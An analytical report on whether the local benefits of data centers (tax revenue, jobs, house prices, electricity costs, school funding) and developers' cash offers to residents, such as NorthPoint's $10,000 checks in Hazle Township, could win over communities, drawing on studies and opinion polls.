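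The state can lose money while Loudoun gains it because different governments collect the two taxes. When a company installs a server in Loudoun, the county taxes it every year, but the state gives up most of the sales tax on the purchase. The $1.6 billion loss is spread across all Virginians, at about $180 a person, while the property tax goes to a few counties. Virginia also distributes part of its sales tax to school districts according to how many children live there, so a county without data centers loses school money and has no data center property tax to offset it.

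Sowers reports that opponents say the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in. That looks wrong for the state as a whole, unless the exemption has grown a lot since fiscal 2025, which is possible. The exemption costs more than Loudoun alone collects, but Loudoun and Prince William together expect to collect about $1.85 billion.

A sales tax exemption loses the state revenue only if the companies would have come anyway. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2019 that 90 percent of the exempted investment would not have happened in the state without the incentive, according to SDI Alliance's *Loudon Tax Incentives*. The Brookings researchers disagree, at least about the very large data centers that technology companies build for themselves. They put state incentives at about 2 percent of construction investment in the counties that host them, and argue that companies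 choose locations for their power, land and fiber-optic lines. Their argument seems stronger today than it would have been in 2019, because sites with enough power are now scarce. For data centers that rent space to other firms, incentives are 62 percent of investment and could matter a great deal.

In June, Virginia adopted the country's first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use but kept the exemption, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Tony Howard, who heads the Loudoun Chamber of Commerce and opposes the tax. A data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts would owe about $9.6 million a year.

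### Jobs and incomes

Data centers need few workers once they are running. The mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects 150 to 200 jobs from them, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say*. Construction employs more people, but *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), a review of the research, describes those jobs as largely temporary and reports that models usually show smaller gains when they account for workers leaving other employers for data centers.

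To measure the overall effect, researchers have to estimate how a place would have done without its data center. In research published by Brookings, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that got a large data center with places where a developer announced one but canceled it. A company had found both kinds of site suitable, so the comparison removes much of the difference between them. They studied 2003 to 2024 and found that data processing employment rose 56 percent over the first decade, but this and the other gains amounted to only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, though these results are not especially favorable to them.

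The design relies on only 52 canceled projects, and some developers may have pulled out because the local economy or power supply had worsened, which would make the completed projects look better. Site Selection's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* reports an earlier version of the results, in which total private employment rose 4 to 5 percent and wages rose 3 to 4 percent. The researchers revised those findings after they expanded their sample.

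Yue and Zeng found larger effects in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (2026). They compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment was 0.9 percent higher in the first three years and about 3.5 percent higher in the longer term, while wages rose about 5 percent and household income 1.9 percent. Almost all of the job and wage gains were in metropolitan counties, which have contractors and suppliers nearby. The gains were negligible in less populous counties, although Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*, an account of the same research, mentions a small drop in unemployment. The method can't fully separate the effects of data centers from other growth, since a county that attracts one may have been about to grow faster anyway. Bahar and Wright found that counties with data centers were growing faster before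 the facilities arrived.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to solve this problem with instruments, which are factors that affect where data centers go but should not otherwise affect the local economy. The May version of the paper used a county's distance from older fiber-optic lines and its share of the country's college-educated urban population in 1980, combined with the growth of data centers abroad. Across counties from 1995 to 2020, employment grew 3.9 percent more where cumulative data center revenue was about 2.7 times higher. The effect on construction jobs was much larger by 2005 than by 2020.

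The college measure is questionable, because educated cities grew after 1995 for many reasons. When the researchers compared counties only within the same state, the effect on employment fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the instruments with measures of terrain and access points to the fiber network, and still found gains in employment and income.

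Total income can rise without each resident earning more. In the May version, total wages and the number of tax returns both rose 5.9 percent by 2020, which suggests that the county had more earners but their average pay hardly changed. This fits Bahar and Wright's finding on wages. Trump's claim about local incomes is therefore plausible if it refers to the size of a metropolitan economy, but weak if it refers to the pay of people who already live in a rural host community.

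### House prices

House prices seem to rise across a county. Bahar and Wright estimate an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Alvarez and colleagues find a gain even when they compare counties within the same state. But jobs or lower taxes can raise prices across a county without raising those of the houses next to a data center.

Researchers have so far found little sign that data centers lower the value of nearby houses. George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) describes a study of 2023 home sales in Northern Virginia. The study compared prices at different distances from data centers in that single year, so it can't show whether the data centers raised them. The study's author attributes the higher prices partly to amenities and good planning.

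A Princeton thesis, *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026), has a better design. It compared homes within 1.5 miles of a data center in Virginia or Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away, before and after the data center was complete. The average effect on prices was close to zero. But if prices had already fallen when the company announced the project, comparing them before and after completion could miss much of the loss. In an Indiana study that the City of Linn Valley, Kansas, describes to residents, homes near large data centers similarly gained about as much value from 2021 to 2026 as the surrounding market.

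The city also warns that neither market resembles rural Kansas. Developers are building new data centers in less populated areas, where past results may not apply. The typical large data center in 2026 has 32 housing units per square mile around it, down from 116 in 2017, according to an analysis in Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* Where home prices do rise, owners gain, while renters and first-time buyers pay more.

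### Electricity bills

Researchers disagree about whether data centers raise or lower household electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that they lower prices. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) projects the largest increase, for Texas.

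| Study | Comparison | Period | Effect on electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States with more and less data center growth | 2015–2024 | Household prices fell about 0.4% for each 10% rise in data center capacity |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Counties with more and less data center growth | 1995–2020 | Average prices rose, but with no clear effect within states |
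| Yue and Zeng | Counties with and without data centers, where utilities are local enough to measure | Before and after the first opening | Retail prices rose about 5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | A model of Texas that adds 371 announced projects | To 2030 | Household costs rise 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in one representative case |

Prices can fall because much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power plants that cost the same however much power customers use. If a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer shares those costs and everyone else pays less. If the grid is full, the utility has to buy power from more expensive plants or build new ones, and prices rise.

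Watten and colleagues studied years when many grids still had spare capacity, and warn that shortages could reverse their result. Orders for gas turbines are now backlogged and transformers are hard to get. In the PJM grid, which supplies 65 million people in Virginia and 12 other states, the cost of power supply rose more than sixfold within a year, to $14.7 billion. Brookings attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centers.

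The area studied also matters, because statewide averages can hide an increase at one small utility, while the utilities that Yue and Zeng could isolate may not be typical. Watten and colleagues, two of whom work for the power industry's research institute, predict data center growth from the length of the interstate highways planned in each state in 1947, because fiber-optic lines often follow highways. This method works only if highway mileage is linked to power prices solely through data centers, after accounting for population and economic output, but a state's geography could easily affect both mileage and prices. Their estimate is also about half as large for 2019 to 2024. The Texas result is a forecast that assumes companies will build the projects they have announced.

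If the forecast is right, a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $197 more a year. About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. Even if a company kept its March pledge to pay for the grid upgrades it needs, households would still face the higher wholesale prices. New gas plants near the data centers would cut the increase to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $110 a year, which partly supports Trump's demand that companies supply their own power. Most households paying the higher price would live outside the host communities, so a local dividend would not reach them.

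### Whether the money reaches teachers

Data center counties spend more on schools. Prince William County's *FY2027 Budget* says its schools get 57.23 percent of general revenue under a standing agreement. If that split applies to all the projected data center revenue, the schools' share is about $315 million. Loudoun's 2027 budget gives its schools $105 million more than the year before. Medlin (2026) reports in *How data center projects impact Illinois schools* that tax revenue for school districts is one of the main promises that come with new projects in northern Illinois.

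These figures do not show how much of the money goes to teachers' pay. Districts also use it to hire staff, open schools and pay for buses, and Rizer has credited data center revenue with helping Loudoun build 36 schools in 15 years. No published study appears to track teachers' salaries before and after data centers arrive.

The closest evidence comes from wind farms, which also bring valuable, taxable equipment to places with few people. *School district revenue shocks, resource allocations, and student achievement* (Brunner, Hoen and Hyman, 2022) uses data on every US wind energy installation from 1995 through 2016 to compare changes in school districts that gained wind farms with changes in other districts over the same years. Because the wind farms arrived at different times, the researchers could also check whether budgets changed when the turbines arrived. This separates the effect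 of the new revenue from other trends fairly well.

School district revenue rose substantially, and spending on buildings and equipment rose with it. Day-to-day spending grew only modestly, and class sizes and teachers' salaries changed little or not at all. Test scores did not improve, and in Texas, where the researchers could follow students for longer, high school completion did not change.

*Wind farms bring windfalls for rural schools*, in The Conversation, attributes much of this to school finance laws. As a district's tax base grows, the state usually cuts its aid for running costs, not construction, so building a gym costs the district less than raising pay. In Berkeley Lab's *Study Sheds Light on Wind Energy Taxes and Schools*, Brunner said that to get better results, states and counties would have to direct more of the revenue to measures such as hiring staff.

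Data centers could turn out differently because they can bring in far more money than a wind farm, and because Virginia's aid formula ignores the value of servers. Bonuses are also easier to fund than raises, because a district can stop paying them. Fayette County employs roughly 1,500 teachers, so a $5,000 bonus for each would cost about $7.5 million, less than a fifth of the $40 million its superintendent expects. But the wind farm results suggest that teachers will get little of the money unless a contract or law reserves it for them.

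### How much is left to share

Even Loudoun has little uncommitted money. The Loudoun Coalition says data center revenue is rising 14 percent, which would be an increase of about $160 million, or $1,100 per household, to a total of $1.3 billion. The same budget adds $105 million for schools, $30 million to maintain current services and $28.5 million for county employees' pay, which together would use up the increase.

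To pay a large dividend, Loudoun would have to cut services or raise the tax rate it has spent a decade lowering. If it raised the rate, homeowners would get a check but also pay a higher tax bill. Renters would gain, and owners of expensive houses would probably lose, because a lower tax rate saves them more than they would get from a check of the same size for everyone.

A rural county with a new data center project and no tax abatement has more freedom to share the revenue, provided it decides how before building the money into its budget. Where officials have already waived most of the tax, the company would have to fund any sizable dividend.

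## Payments that developers have offered to residents

Developers began offering residents money before Trump proposed a dividend. In June 2026, NorthPoint Development promised $10,000 to each eligible household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania. In October, Digital Realty offered yearly credits to households in De Soto, Kansas. Other companies have paid for a recreation center, an animal shelter and large bonuses for teachers. Most of these deals are too recent for their results to be known, but they are the closest there has been to a trial of Trump's idea.

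### NorthPoint's $10,000 checks in Hazle Township

NorthPoint, a developer from Kansas City, Missouri, wants to put 15 data center buildings on 1,280 acres in Hazle Township, a former mining community in eastern Pennsylvania. Ed Negra, a retiree who lives in Eagle Rock Resort, a gated community above the site, told the news agency AFP that residents knew nothing of the project until they heard chainsaws in late 2024. eNCA published AFP's report as *I call it a bribe* (2026).

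In November 2025, before NorthPoint had offered residents any money, Hazle Township's supervisors unanimously rejected its application in front of more than 200 residents, according to the campaign group Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025). They cited zoning, and the township also adopted a temporary moratorium on data centers. NorthPoint appealed to the county court. In May 2026, with the appeal pending, it announced a $30 million fund, partly to offset short-term increases in residents' utility bills, according to The Dallas Post's *Hazle Township data center developer announces community development package*. A month later it raised the offer to $165 million.

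Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household* reports that about 4,500 households would share $45 million. The township would get $105 million, in 15 yearly payments of $7 million, for purposes such as a police force and lower trash fees. Another $15 million would fund grants for job training, the arts and youth programs. The township's share is more than twice the households' share, at about $1,560 per household each year, though the checks attracted most of the attention.

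News outlets disagree about the conditions on NorthPoint's payments. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes the payments as having "no catch." TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026) says they depend on approval of the first building. Times Leader reported stricter terms at the time. The company would pay when the first building receives its occupancy certificate, which allows the owner to start using a finished building. AFP also describes a check that comes once the data center is running.

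NorthPoint would therefore have to overcome the township's rejection, get its permits and finish a building before anyone was paid. Heatmap may have meant that households don't have to do anything in return, and none of these reports mentions a requirement to support the project or drop an objection. But most people would call it a catch that residents would be paid only if the data center opens.

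The delay lowers the check's present value. If the first building opened in three years, $10,000 would be worth about $8,600 today at a discount rate of 5 percent, the yearly return used to convert future money into today's money.

The $10,000 check is a large sum for many households. TechSpot, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, puts the median household income in Hazle at about $60,000, so the check equals about two months' income. One in six residents lives below the poverty line. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher in Eagle Rock, told AFP that $10,000 is "a lot of money" for a struggling young couple, but called it "a drop in the bucket" compared with what his home could lose in value.

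If a $300,000 house lost just over 3 percent of its value, the loss would cancel out the check. Studies have found little sign of such losses near existing data centers, but the effect could be different at a resort where buyers paid for a forest view. Some residents have shown interest in the money, though nobody seems to have counted how many would accept the project in exchange for it.

The $10,000 payments also exclude residents of neighboring Sugarloaf Township, where people are fighting a high-voltage power line that would probably supply the data center. One resident, Erika Cook, faces an eminent domain case that could force her to sell part of her land to the line's developer for a transmission tower. She would be paid for that land.

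In October the cleared site was idle because a court had halted construction, and NorthPoint was still sending letters. The company's challenge to the township's rejection was unresolved in late September, and no ruling appears to have come since.

### Why residents called the checks a bribe

When NorthPoint announced the package in June, a member of a local Facebook group that opposes the project called it "bribery," and both Negra and Fasnacht called it a bribe in October. It is almost certainly not a bribe in the legal sense, which is a payment meant to corrupt an official's decision. NorthPoint made its offer openly, to thousands of people who have no vote on the application.

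The order of events helps explain the residents' complaint. The supervisors had already turned NorthPoint down over zoning problems that a payment would not fix. NorthPoint then offered $30 million, and a month later it offered more than five times as much. Supervisors answer to the township's voters, so a payment to every household gives those voters a reason to press for a different decision even if the zoning problems remain. TechSpot adds that some residents suspect NorthPoint and local officials of withholding details from the public, and this suspicion makes a generous offer look worse.

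The equal size of the checks has also caused resentment. Ed Parks, who lives in Eagle Rock, said the company was trying "to drive a wedge" between people next to the site and people a couple of miles away. Equal checks could have that effect. If, for example, 500 households lived close enough to lose $30,000 each and the township's other 4,000 lost nothing, a $10,000 check per household would leave the 4,000 with a gain of $10,000 each and the 500 with a loss of $20,000 each.

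NorthPoint could avoid that result without spending more. In this example, $15 million would fully compensate the 500 nearest households, and the remaining $30 million would give each of the others $7,500. This plan would be harder to run, because someone would have to decide which households qualify for full compensation and how much each has lost. But it would look much more like compensation for damage than like a payment for political support.

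The condition itself is defensible, because the harms of a running data center occur only if it runs, and no company would pay for a project it never built. Brent Miles, NorthPoint's chief marketing officer, says he came up with the idea at a public hearing to answer residents' fair question, "What's in it for me?" Residents would probably have received the offer better if it had come before the site was cleared and the application rejected.

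Some researchers argue that offering people money can turn them against a project by weakening their civic reasons to agree, an effect called crowding out. Hazle is poor evidence for this effect. Residents may have found the checks insulting, but they were already furious about noise, pollution and the lack of warning when the first offer arrived.

### Digital Realty's credits in De Soto

De Soto, Kansas, is a town of about 7,000 people near Kansas City with several data centers already under construction. In June, Digital Realty, which owns data centers and rents them to other companies, announced that it had bought about 1,440 acres there for about $475 million. The company currently plans to use only 274 of those acres, next to a Panasonic battery plant, for two buildings that would cost $7.5 billion and draw more than 600 megawatts.

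De Soto's planning commission backed a data center project in late September, while opponents were petitioning for a ban on such developments, according to a Kansas City television station's report, *Second hyper-scale data center moves forward in De Soto* (Ledonne, 2026). The company made its first offer to households about two weeks later. *De Soto data center plans to offer $1,000 to households* (Ledonne, 2026) describes credits of up to $1,000 for every household and neighbors who were unsure about them.

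A data center developer has offered each household in De Soto, Kansas, $1,000 a year in utility and property tax credits for ten years, according to CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026). The headline suggests a payment to each person, but the total cost confirms that the offer is per household. The Mirror's *De Soto city council postpones step toward $7.5 billion data center campus* (2026) puts that cost at $20 million over the ten years, beginning in 2027, whereas paying every resident $1,000 a year would cost about $70 million.

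Even if the credit is paid per household, $20 million looks a little low. It would cover the full $1,000 a year for 2,000 households, and a town of 7,000 people probably has at least 2,500. An equal split among 2,500 households would give each $800 a year. The company may therefore plan to pay some households less than $1,000, as the words "up to" allow, or it may expect some not to claim the whole credit.

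A household that does get the full amount would receive $10,000 in total, the same figure as in Hazle. Because the money arrives over ten years, it is worth less today. With a payment at the end of each year and a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value is

PV = $1,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) / 0.05 ≈ $7,700

NorthPoint's single check would be worth more than this if it arrived within about five years, and less if it arrived later. De Soto's ten years of credits would start in 2027, probably well before the campus is finished. Digital Realty presumably won't pay them unless the city approves the project, but they don't seem to depend on a building being open, as NorthPoint's check does.

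Digital Realty would also get back 80 percent of the new property tax its campus generates, as reimbursement for eligible project costs. The campus would join a tax increment financing district, where added property tax from new development helps pay for that development instead of going to general budgets. The credits for residents cost the company $2 million a year. If the campus generates more than $2.5 million a year in new property tax, as a project this expensive almost surely would, the company will get back more than it gives residents for as long as it has eligible costs to claim. The other 20 percent of the new tax would go to infrastructure in the district and cleanup of the former ammunition plant on which it stands.

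De Soto expects to collect $6 million a year in sales tax on the electricity the two buildings buy, three times what the household credits would cost each year, along with about $6.2 million in fees once the campus is complete. Patrick Reavey, the city's attorney, told the council that "this is a fantastic project for the city" in economic and legal terms. The city could in principle use part of the sales tax to pay residents its own dividend.

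On November 19 the council postponed its vote on the development plan and the tax district because members wanted more time to review a 150-page document. They expected to return to the vote at their next business meeting, and the project still needs many other approvals. The city's officials seem more favorable to the project than Hazle's, but they were favorable before the offer of credits, so it is hard to attribute much of their support to it.

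### Half-price internet in Memphis

In June 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX offered half-price internet to residents near its data center site in Memphis, Tennessee, according to TechSpot. SpaceX owns both the AI company xAI and the satellite internet service Starlink.

The value of this offer depends on what people would otherwise buy. A household paying $100 a month for Starlink would save $600 a year, but one paying another provider $60 a month would save only $120 a year by switching to Starlink at $50. Someone who is content with their current service, or has none and can't afford even half price, gets nothing. The company may spend much less by discounting its own product than by giving residents the same amount in cash, and the discount could bring it new customers.

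Unlike NorthPoint, xAI already had a data center, which had been running in Memphis since 2024, so its internet discount was not a payment for permission to build the first one. The discount could still help xAI get permits for expansion. The main complaint there has been about pollution from the gas turbines that xAI uses for power, which cheaper internet does not reduce. Residents worried about the air would presumably prefer that xAI spend the money on cleaner generators.

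### A recreation center, an animal shelter and bonuses for teachers

Companies have more often paid for things the whole community can use. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026), an article on the news site NOTUS, describes several such deals. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million to renovate a recreation center in Saline, Michigan, which will get a waterfall and a lazy river. Compass Datacenters gave $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas.

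These gifts are small compared with the projects. The data center near Saline costs $43 billion, so the recreation center is worth about 23 cents for every $1,000 of that cost. The data center is in Saline Township, while the recreation center belongs to the city of Saline, a separate government. Township residents may well use the pool, but the city that received the gift is not strictly the host community.

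The Louisiana case is closest to what Trump described on the White House driveway. Teachers in Richland Parish, where Meta is building one of its largest data centers, got bonuses of $50,000, close to a year's pay for many teachers in the state. The bonuses show that data center money can reach teachers in large amounts, whereas wind farm money mostly did not.

Hoplamazian describes the bonuses as coming from Meta. For the dividend idea, it would matter whether Meta gave the teachers the money or the school system paid them out of taxes on the project. Meta could stop a gift whenever it chose, while tax-funded bonuses could last only as long as the revenue, and tax revenue from construction falls once the building is done. Either way, the bonuses came after Meta had begun to build, so they rewarded a community that had already accepted the project.

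In Florida, the developers of Project Tango proposed to hide their building behind a small forest of pines, palms and native shrubs, but the project still failed. Unlike an animal shelter, the trees would have directly addressed one complaint, the sight of the building.

Politicians of both parties have encouraged such deals. Maryland's energy office, under Democratic Governor Wes Moore, told counties to write "wish lists" for developers. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, proposed free electricity for towns willing to host data centers. Unlike NorthPoint's approach, a wish list lets the community say what it wants before the company makes an offer, which is an advantage, but it can also lead officials to judge a project by the gifts that come with it.

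### Promises and contracts

The offers differ in whether anyone could force the company to pay.

| Place | Who would benefit | When | Condition | What holds the company to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazle Township | Eligible households, $10,000 each | Once | First building ready for use | An announcement and letters |
| De Soto | Households, up to $1,000 a year | Yearly for ten years from 2027 | Presumably approval | An announcement, unless the city writes it into an agreement |
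| Memphis | Neighbors who subscribe to Starlink | While the discount lasts | Being a customer | The terms of the discount |
| Richland Parish | Teachers, $50,000 each | Already paid | None known | Nothing needed for money already paid |
| Saline | Users of the recreation center | Over the next few years | None known | Any written gift agreement with the city |

It is doubtful that NorthPoint's package is legally binding yet, although the company calls it "binding financial commitments." Under American contract law, a court will generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave or promised something in return, and Hazle's households have not promised NorthPoint anything. Courts sometimes make an exception for a person who reasonably relied on a promise and lost money as a result, for example by paying for a new roof that they could not otherwise afford. A family that had only waited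 for its check would have a weak case.

A community benefit agreement solves this problem by making the developer's promise part of an exchange. A coalition of residents' groups might promise to support the project, or at least not to sue, in return for payments or noise limits. Local governments can sign such agreements too, but they have to be more careful about what they give in return, since in many states a board can't sell its vote on a zoning question.

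The value of such a contract depends on its terms. It should bind whoever buys the site, because developers often sell or lease what they build. Hoplamazian reports that the Hazle campus would be for Amazon. The contract should also specify the payment dates and what happens if the company stops after building two of the 15 buildings. It can require the developer to put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until it is due. Residents who did not sign may be unable to sue unless the agreement gives them that right.

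The easiest way to let each household enforce a $10,000 promise would be to ask the household for something in return, such as a signed statement of support, but that would look far more like a bribe than the offer NorthPoint actually made. An agreement with the township to pay every household, whatever its opinion, would avoid this problem. However, Hazle's supervisors are in litigation with NorthPoint, and one of them declined in May even to comment on its first package.

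A contract would also force the parties to settle claims that are now vague. NorthPoint promises to conserve two acres for every acre it clears, for a total of more than 1,100 conserved acres. That implies clearing about 550 acres, but AFP describes more than 1,200 acres as already cleared. AFP may have counted the whole site and NorthPoint only part of it. A signed map would let residents check which figure is right. The company also promises that noise at the property line will be no louder than a dishwasher. A contract would need to turn that into a decibel limit and name someone to measure the noise.

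### The industry's response to Trump

NorthPoint made its offer three months before Trump first mentioned a dividend, and Digital Realty announced its credits between his September remarks and his October post. So the idea of paying residents was already spreading among developers who faced opposition. Digital Realty told CBS News that it has "a responsibility to help strengthen the communities" that make its growth possible.

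Marc Boroditsky of Nebius answered Trump more directly, but he counts investment in education and jobs as a dividend and did not commit to household checks. The deals in Saline and Ellis County loosely fit his definition. His answer is understandable as a business decision. A recreation center has a fixed price and brings publicity when it opens. If one town gets $10,000 per household, the next will probably ask for the same, and at that rate payments in a county of 50,000 households would total $500 million.

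In small communities, though, the industry could afford to pay residents. Cleanview counts nearly 680 planned data centers, and paying $45 million at each would total about $31 billion, less than the cost of the campus near Saline alone. Many planned data centers are much smaller than NorthPoint's and couldn't support a payment that large, but cost is not the main obstacle for the largest ones.

### Whether a payment has changed a community's mind

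Among these cases, the one in Saline Township, Michigan, most closely fits Trump's claim that a financial deal can make an unpopular data center popular. In September 2025, the township board voted against rezoning farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, and the board settled within weeks. The settlement, which a judge entered as a court order, let the project go ahead and committed the developer to pay about $14 million, mostly for fire departments and farmland preservation.

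The township made a financial deal and changed its official "no" to a "yes." But it was a small government facing a lawsuit it could have lost, which gave it a strong reason to settle even without the money. The project did not become popular either, and residents kept protesting after the settlement. Richland Parish may fit Trump's claim better, since teachers who got $50,000 probably think well of Meta. But that would not show what they thought before, or what everyone else in the parish thinks.

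The few payment offers that reach the national news are a poor sample. Reporters have little to write about when a company and a town agree on a payment early and nobody objects, so these successes are probably undercounted. Trump could have such places in mind. But companies publicize their gifts, and a community that accepted an animal shelter from a developer might have accepted the data center without it.

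Comparing towns that got offers with towns that did not can also mislead. Developers offer the most money where opposition is strongest, so the towns with the largest offers will tend to be hostile even if the payments help. In Hazle, for example, NorthPoint came up with the checks only after the township had rejected it. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch, and a handful of well-known offers can't show how many of those projects a payment would have saved. To measure the effect of payments, researchers would have to survey the same residents before and after an offer, as well as people in similar towns that received none.

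## Polls on data centers and on payments, and the November 2026 elections

No pollster appears to have surveyed the same residents before and after a developer offered them money, so the closest evidence on whether payments change residents' views comes from national polls and the votes that dozens of communities took on November 3. In two of the polls, pollsters asked people to name a price for accepting a data center. The polls also show how far opinion had turned against data centers before Trump proposed a dividend.

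### Pew's survey in the summer of 2026

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 American adults from July 20 to August 9, repeating questions it had asked in January. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) gives the share who called data centers "mostly bad" in each of five areas.

| Area | January | July–August | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
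| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 |

Only 4 percent said data centers were mostly good for the environment, and the same share said so about energy costs and quality of life. More than 40 percent gave some other answer on each question, so many people still had no firm view.

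Sixty percent of respondents said a new data center in their area would make them uncomfortable, including 68 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Pogorelec, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*, 2026). Republicans had been less critical than Democrats, but they were quickly becoming more critical. The share of Republicans who thought data centers were mostly bad for quality of life nearby rose from 24 percent in January to 42 percent by the summer.

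Among rural residents, the share who called data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 32 to 50 percent. Their opinion matters more than it used to because 67 percent of planned data centers are in rural areas, compared with 13 percent of those now operating (Seets and Radde, 2026, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*).

The answers on tax revenue offer some support for a dividend. Fewer than a quarter of adults called data centers mostly good for local tax revenue, although Loudoun County gets almost 40 percent of its tax revenue from them. Residents may not connect a lower tax rate with a nearby data center, and they would be much more likely to notice a check. But complaints about quality of life grew fastest, and a check does little to improve that.

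### Why polls on local opposition disagree

Pew asked about comfort, while other pollsters asked whether people would oppose a data center near them and found that 34 to 75 percent would. The highest figure comes from an August poll of 2,045 registered voters by Heatmap News's data service, Heatmap Pro, as described by TechRadar. The lowest comes from Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs and gave its results to Axios (2026).

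Four other polls fall in between. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) presents Gallup's results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adult citizens, and Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,045 likely voters for *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. The polling firm Public First worked on the fourth poll with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers built. The results are in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026).

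| Poll | Date | Opposed to a data center nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro, via TechRadar | August | 75% |
| Gallup, via Jones | Published in May | About 70% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 61% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November | 57% |
| Public First and ITIF | August | 46% |
| Milltown Partners, via Axios | Published in July | 34% |

The polls' results differ partly because more people took a side in some polls than in others. In ITIF's poll, 46 percent were opposed, 26 percent were in favor, and 28 percent chose neither. In Rasmussen's, 57 percent were opposed, 35 percent were in favor, and 8 percent chose neither. Among people who took a side, opposition was similar, at 64 percent in ITIF's poll and 62 percent in Rasmussen's.

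The same adjustment brings Milltown's figure only to 47 percent. But its respondents showed little enthusiasm, since nearly half supported a temporary ban on construction and only 16 percent opposed one.

Poll results also depend on whether the question mentions AI. ITIF asked about building more data centers in the country for different purposes. Support exceeded opposition by 18 percentage points for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but opposition exceeded support by 2 points for training AI models. Gallup asked specifically about AI data centers, which may help explain its high figure.

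The results also depend on when each poll was taken, because opposition was rising. Annenberg's figure for opposition was 49 percent in a survey that ended in March, and it rose 12 points by July. In an earlier Heatmap poll, more than seven in ten were opposed, up from just over four in ten the previous fall.

### What a payment would have to outweigh

Concerns about quality of life may drive opposition to data centers more than electricity bills do. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans that YouGov carried out for Harvard researchers in November 2025. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices. That gap fell by about half once the researchers accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth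 and quality of life. Perceived quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

This finding deserves some caution because "quality of life" is so broad that asking about it is almost the same as asking whether someone wants the project, so a strong link with support is not surprising. Average opinion in that survey was also almost exactly neutral, and the public has become more hostile since.

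When ITIF's pollsters asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49 percent of respondents preferred to leave it empty and 33 percent chose a data center. Seb Wride, head of research at Public First, thinks this opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general."

A University of Virginia experiment supports his view. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned people to consider a data center, a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear power plant. They concluded that people judged the other three facilities on their pros and cons, but judged the data center by their opinion of the AI industry. A resident who objects to AI might see a dividend from an AI company as one more reason for suspicion.

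### Heatmap's question about a one-time payment

Heatmap Pro surveyed 2,500 registered voters in early to mid-October, after Trump's first remarks but before he posted about dividends. It asked what one-time cash payment, if any, they would accept in return for a data center near them. Respondents could name up to $999,999 or answer that no amount was enough. The question measures willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person says they would agree to something unwanted.

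A majority refused any amount, according to Heatmap News. Among the rest, the median was about $10,000 and the mean was $146,000.

The mean is a poor guide to what payments would cost because it depends heavily on the people who entered the maximum, $999,999. If everyone else who named a price averaged $10,000, about 14 percent of all those who named a price must have entered the maximum to produce a mean of $146,000. If the survey had capped answers at $99,999, the same people would have produced a mean of about $22,000. Some of those who entered $999,999 probably meant that no amount would be enough.

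The median is more useful. The share of all voters who would accept $10,000 is

A = (1 − r) × F

where r is the share who refuse any amount and F is the share of the others who named $10,000 or less. With a median of $10,000, F is about half. It could be higher, because many people choose round numbers, and everyone who wrote exactly $10,000 counts as accepting it. The table shows the result for three possible refusal rates.

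| Refuse any amount | Accept $10,000 if F is 50% | Accept $10,000 if F is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 24% | 29% |
| 60% | 20% | 24% |
| 70% | 15% | 18% |

About a quarter of voters, and quite possibly fewer, would accept the sum that NorthPoint offered in Hazle Township. No one-time payment, however large, would have persuaded a majority of the sample.

Heatmap Pro's August poll found 75 percent opposed to a local data center, which leaves a quarter in favor or undecided. The quarter who would take $10,000 could be largely these same people, so the payment may win over few opponents.

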